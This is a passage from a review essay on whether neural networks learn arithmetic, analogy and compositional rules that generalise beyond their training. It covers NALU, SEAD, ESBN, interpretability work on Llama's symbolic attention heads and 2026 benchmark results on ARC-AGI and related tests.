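Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) built arithmetic into a network more directly in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. Their layer receives each number as a single quantity, so it has to generalise to larger values instead of longer strings. An ordinary layer can learn to add with a weight of 0.98 instead of 1, which gives an error of only 0.2 on an input of 10 but 20 on an input of 1,000. Their addition unit therefore pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1, so that it subtracts, ignores or adds each input.

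The full design, the NALU, has a second path that multiplies by adding logarithms, so it computes 3 × 4 as exp(log 3 + log 4) = 12. A learned gate chooses between the paths. Outside the training range, the NALU had no measurable error on addition, subtraction and multiplication, while LSTMs trained on the same operations did about as badly as an untrained network. The NALU did make errors on division, and it failed completely at division when the numbers arrived one after another.

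Trask and colleagues also tested the units on images. They trained networks to add up ten handwritten digits, then tested them on sums of a thousand. With the addition unit, the sums were off by 57 on average, against 8,812 for an LSTM. A thousand digits add up to about 4,500, so this error was a little over 1%. Some error remained because another part of the network had to recognise each digit and sometimes got it wrong.

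The gains were hard to obtain reliably. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, trained each design 100 times from different starting weights and counted how often it found an almost exact solution. In each problem, the network had to add up two groups of numbers from 100 inputs and then combine the two sums. The inputs lay between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test.

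| Design (% of runs that succeeded) | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition unit alone | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Addition unit followed by multiplication unit | – | – | 31 | 0 |
| Ordinary linear layers | 100 | 7 | – | – |

Madsen and Johansen write that their results do not differ from the original ones, and that their point is how much success depends on the starting weights, which the original error scores had not shown. The table also shows that a designer who knows the operation in advance can pick the right unit and do much better, at least for addition and subtraction. The NALU had to learn which operation to use, and it usually failed.

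*Neural Power Units* (2020) attributes part of the trouble to the logarithm, which destabilises training. The logarithm also discards the sign of a number, so the NALU's multiplication path gives 12 for −3 × 4. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, found that later designs were hard to compare because researchers had set up the same basic experiment differently, so they built a common benchmark.

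### Position labels and repeated layers

Transformers that add digit by digit have a different problem, because the digits they must combine are further apart in longer numbers. In 345+278, the network must combine the 5 with the 8 four symbols later. With two 20-digit numbers, the matching digit is 21 symbols later. Position coupling solves this by giving digits of the same place value the same position label, so the 5 and the 8 share one. A match between two labels is a coincidence in He and Wu's sense. But the label is still a coordinate, and sums longer than those in training contain labels that the network was not trained on.

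A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can make more passes for a longer sum, much as the recursive models do. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, says that methods of both kinds stop working at two or three times the training length. That is too low as a general limit for transformers. In a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, cited by He and Wu, transformers marked positions with rotations of periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 and copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of the four periods. Like the rings, these cycles have no common factors, but they label positions in a standard engineering design.

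### Addition as a wave of carries

Wei's own system, SEAD, is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell holds one position of the sum, and its next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. A small convolutional network learns the rule. When running, SEAD rounds each cell to a definite symbol after every step, so small errors cannot build up, and it stops when no cell changes.

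In 0111 + 0001 (7 + 1), the rightmost column produces a carry, which moves one place to the left at each step until it reaches a column with two zeros. Adding 1 to a number made entirely of ones is slowest because the carry has to cross the whole number. For a million bits, this took 1,000,001 steps, while random numbers of the same length took 22 because their carries soon stop.

SEAD has 99 trainable weights, and Wei trained it on 16-bit numbers in about 24 seconds. It was correct on every sum tested, up to a million bits. Wei motivates the design partly by the brain, where signals between neurons take time and spread from place to place. But most of the argument comes from physics, and the result is a type of system that John von Neumann described in the last century.

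The training data explain much of this success. Wei trained SEAD on the correct next state for every step, rather than on problems and their answers. A step of binary addition depends on two bits and an incoming carry, which makes eight cases, and short numbers include them all. By contrast, He and Wu's controllers had to find a procedure for addition from problems and answers alone, which is much harder and allowed some of them to learn a wrong rule.

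## The same kinds of task with no brain-derived parts

Wei's SEAD learned addition with the help of a suitable design and the correct state after every step. Large language models are built and trained without such help. They are transformers trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, then trained further on answering questions and solving problems. They have no built-in grid code, hippocampal memory, or fast and slow loops. If general methods and computation are enough, as the bitter lesson suggests, these models should still handle analogies, arithmetic and spatial puzzles.

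### Analogies and the altered alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Taylor Webb had earlier helped design the ESBN, which binds items to roles in an external memory. One set of problems was a text-based matrix test with the same rule structure as Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings without any training on these tasks, and GPT-4 did better still in early tests. STSN had trained on matrix problems and still failed on values outside its training range, although it had to work from pictures, which is harder.

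Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell questioned how general this ability was. Some of their problems used strings of letters. For example, if abcd changes to abce, then ijkl should change to ijkm. A model could get this right because its training text is full of the ordinary alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order with each problem. If the new alphabet begins g, t, a, m, r and gta changes to gtm, then tam should change to tar. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

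Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the problems about as well as people. The reply makes it plausible that the models had grasped the analogy but miscounted. But the people in the experiment could find the next letter in a list without a computer, so the critics were right that the models depended on familiar material.

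### Variables inside a language model

These scores don't show how a language model solves an analogy. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of Llama3-70B, an openly available model. The study used the ABA and ABB patterns on which Webb and colleagues had tested the ESBN. Each prompt contained two complete examples made of random words and a third with its last word missing, such as "lamp river lamp", "stone green stone", "cloud seven …". The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

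A transformer layer contains many attention heads, which run side by side and each look up information in earlier parts of the text. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads match the last word of each example with the same word earlier in that example. They pass on mainly its role, A or B, instead of the word.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role comes next.
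3. In late layers, retrieval heads look up the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To test whether these heads cause the answer, Yang and colleagues ran pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" is A in "lamp river lamp" but B in "river lamp lamp". They then copied the activity of single heads from one run into the other. With heads of the first two kinds, this pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Retrieval heads responded to a different swap, which kept the rule and exchanged the words. Yang and colleagues also disabled heads, starting with the most influential, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers, the probability fell comparably only after they had disabled almost all of them. The causal tests used only 20 prompts at a time,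 but the contrast was large.

This does resemble the structure that designers had built in by hand. Like the ESBN, the symbol abstraction heads match on appearance and retrieve a role. The retrieval heads match on a role and return a word. Yang and colleagues took the idea for the first stage from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose attention can only return learned role codes. Webb and Jonathan Cohen worked on the ESBN, the abstractor and the Llama study, so they knew what to look for. The disabling experiments guard against seeing a pattern that isn't there, since one that existed only in the researchers' description would not have affected the answers.

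The likeness is approximate because the output of the early and middle heads still contains traces of the particular words, so the variables are not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a problem's subject matter affects how language models reason, as it does with people.

### Varied data instead of built-in structure

An ordinary transformer already has two features that might favour such a mechanism, since it compares items by a dot product and keeps what it matches on separate from what it retrieves. Llama's symbolic heads could therefore come partly from its architecture, even though nobody designed them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to separate the effects of data and architecture.

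To test whether a network used an abstract role, the researchers changed that role inside the network. They averaged the network's activity at the third word separately over many ABA and ABB examples. In a new ABA problem, they subtracted the first average from the activity and added the second. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gave the answer that fits the other rule. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it was near 0% after training on 200 different problems and 100% after training on 100,000. In a separate series with two million problems, it was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, using ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

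A network can therefore give the right answers without using abstract roles. With 100 words and two rules, the networks solved new problems correctly while the flip rate was still low. The flip rate rose sharply only with much longer training.

Li and Webb then altered the architecture. The flip rate stayed at 100% when the network used the same transformation for matching and retrieving, and was about 90% when a small learned network replaced the dot product. They also removed attention and trained a plain feedforward network, which received all the words of a problem at once. It reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

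Another experiment did test OOD generalisation. In training, some words appeared only in role A and others only in role B, and these words swapped roles in the test. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed the test. Feedforward networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 words passed perfectly.

This makes the ESBN's built-in structure look less essential, but that structure may still reduce the data needed. The ESBN needed only a few hundred problems, and its test characters were new to it, whereas the words in Li and Webb's test problems came from the training vocabulary. Their networks also developed only the first of Llama's three mechanisms, and applied the rule to the new words in a different way. The comparison still suggests that networks can learn from varied data much of what a designer would otherwise build in, though they need many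 more examples.

### Does systematic behaviour need an explanation?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain a basic feature of thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that builds sentences from symbols has this property automatically, because both sentences use the same parts, but a network could learn one sentence and not the other.

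Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered the challenge in *Nature* in 2023 with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer on many tiny invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on discs. One operation repeats a disc three times, another puts a disc on both sides of a second one, and another reverses the order of two phrases. The network receives a single string containing a few phrases with their meanings, followed by a phrase to interpret. In the test, one colour has appeared only on its own, never with an operation. The weights stay fixed, so the network has to work out each language from the examples, much as a language model does with a prompt. Lake and Baroni called their best version perfectly systematic and reported that people's answers showed similar patterns. GPT-4, which had far broader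 training, scored 58%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network on new phrases. One, in plain English, is "red surround blue after blue thrice". "After" moves the second part to the front, so the answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network had solved a very similar phrase in the original tests, but it gave the intended answer to this one in 46% of cases across all the ways of assigning words to colours, and in 64% when the examples were shuffled. In the original order, accuracy was 62% when the colour that had appeared only on its own was green and 16% when it was yellow. Of 100 random phrases, the network always got 51 right and always got 25 wrong.

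The network also failed to extrapolate. Operations in the training languages had always produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or just once. It failed even when the phrase and its answer were among the examples and it only had to copy them. When Goodale and Mascarenhas left operations with four discs out of training, the network could not fill the gap reliably, although it had trained on threes and fives. A network generalised worse when all lengths from two to eight were equally common in its training data, so Li and Webb's result should not be taken to mean that any added variety will help.

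Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, so they can only predict that people would do better. But it would be surprising if someone who could repeat a disc eight times could not repeat it nine times.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also raised an objection that test scores cannot settle. They accepted that a network might behave systematically, but asked why every mind that has one of these abilities also has the others. Goodale and Mascarenhas think network theories have so far explained this only through strong constraints on the architecture. The ESBN's separation of roles from appearance is one such constraint. Li and Webb's networks have none, and whether they become systematic depends on how many words and rules they train on. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can take that as support, since no one has found a human mind that understands only half of such sentences. The objection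 does not matter to a designer who only wants correct answers on new inputs.

### Sums with and without written steps

Long sums are hard for a language model because it writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Adding 4,999 and 5,000 gives 9,999, but adding 4,999 and 5,001 gives 10,000, so a difference of one in the last column can change every digit of the answer. A model that answers at once has to work out all the carries within a fixed number of layers before it writes anything. If it writes out the steps, it can start at the right and work through one column at a time. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), language models that solve multi-digit problems develop discrete internal states for this, which nobody designed.

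A model that writes out its steps can still make mistakes. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole sum of n digits right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per digit, that is 98% for 20 digits, 90% for 100 digits and 37% for 1,000. Accuracy then falls gradually as the sums get longer, with no length at which the model suddenly loses the rule. It would fall faster if the model were less reliable at lengths that are rare in its training data. If the model instead writes a short program for a computer to run, length hardly matters, provided the model copies the numbers correctly.

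*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current models depend on written reasoning. The study sampled repeated answers from 18 models, without tools, to 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants. The strictest score is the share of families in which a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row. On the 40 families covering arithmetic, sorting, editing strings and following symbolic rules, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% when it reasoned at length and 55.1% when it reasoned briefly. Only three of these families are arithmetic, so the scores reflect rule-following in general more than arithmetic.

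The smallest models made most of the mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such mistakes, the model applied the rule correctly and worked out the right result step by step, but then wrote a different final answer.

### ARC-AGI in 2026

The ARC-AGI puzzles combine analogy with spatial reasoning. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary transformer, similar in scale to the HRM and the TRM, from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about level with the TRM and a little above the HRM, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like those models, it trains on the test puzzles' demonstrations, but it has no fast and slow states.

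Systems built on large models have gone much further. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, reports a top score of 24% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later four teams passed 85% on the hidden tasks, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The competition systems ran offline on limited hardware. Small models also improved. One with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

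ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and plan. ARC Prize's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the model two scores, one for each of two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long sessions.

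| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | below 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the last three come from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on 18 November. People can solve all the games, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in a shorthand it developed itself.

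The gap between the two columns shows how much a score can depend on memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported this effect from letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history. Whittington and colleagues modelled a store of past experience on the hippocampus, but the stores that engineers added here are records of text and reasoning, with no built-in map or periodic code.

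The results also qualify the claim that scale is enough. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an openly available language model with 176 billion weights, that scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 one. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects and revises their solutions. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices together. The system depends on a large general model, but people designed the procedure around it, and the programs it writes supply the exact steps that a fitted network lacks.

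### Seeing is harder than reasoning

Kelly and colleagues found that most remaining mistakes on easy questions are errors of visual perception and have little to do with rules. These errors made up about 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and most were misjudged positions, directions or paths, or wrong counts of objects. The table gives the strict score for four of the models, in per cent.

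| Model | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5 | 17.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points on maths and symbols but by only 3.1 points on vision. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the maths and language ones. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the scores don't represent easy questions in general.

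Two other vision tests support the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and traced 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what a picture implies but does not show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. For counting items, the share was 62%. These shared failures suggest a common limitation rather than one company's oversight.

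General models can make spatial judgements. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models how objects are placed after something in a scene has moved. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether objects are within a certain distance, the figures were 71.3% and 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The models had no geometric modules, but the results don't establish whether size, data or something else explains their success.

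The general models struggle most with separating a scene into objects, which is a different weakness from the one that brain-derived parts were meant to repair. The grid-code networks and the ESBN were given scenes already separated into objects. Slot attention addresses this problem, but only in far simpler pictures than these.

### How new is a test when nobody outside knows the training data?

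Outsiders need to know a model's training data to judge whether a test is OOD, but the developers of the leading models do not publish theirs. Test designers can therefore only make some kinds of overlap between test and training data unlikely.

A sequence of random words such as "cloud seven cloud" almost certainly never appeared in the model's training data, so the model can't have memorised the answer. But the ABA pattern itself is common in text, so the test, like the ESBN's, puts new items in familiar roles. Shuffling the alphabet is a stronger change, since it also breaks a familiar order.

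Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents models from memorising the answers, but the models may already know the ideas behind the puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept needed for ARC-AGI's evaluation tasks occurs in its training tasks, so the benchmark tests whether models can combine known concepts in new ways. The format is also familiar by now, as 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries in 2026 alone, according to Faisal. The rise from 24% to 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 could reflect better generalisation, practice on similar puzzles or both. ARC-AGI-3 had less time to influence training data, but GPT-6 Astra's result came five months after its games appeared, which was long enough for developers to train on similar ones.

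Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This suggests that old training data still influence the answers. Most of the other failures look different. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of questions, it usually failed on a single variant and solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that lacked the underlying ability would fail the whole family more often. These failures look like unreliability on familiar kinds of problem, which a test of extrapolation would not detect.

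On the rival view, the benchmarks that broadly trained models solve may not be OOD. Someone who just wants a puzzle solved can accept that, but the claim that the models have learned rules needs stronger evidence. The clearest evidence comes from small experiments such as Li and Webb's, where the researchers knew every training example and could reverse the roles of the words. A developer could come closer to that with a large model by searching its training data for near-copies of each test problem and reporting accuracy separately for the problems that have none.
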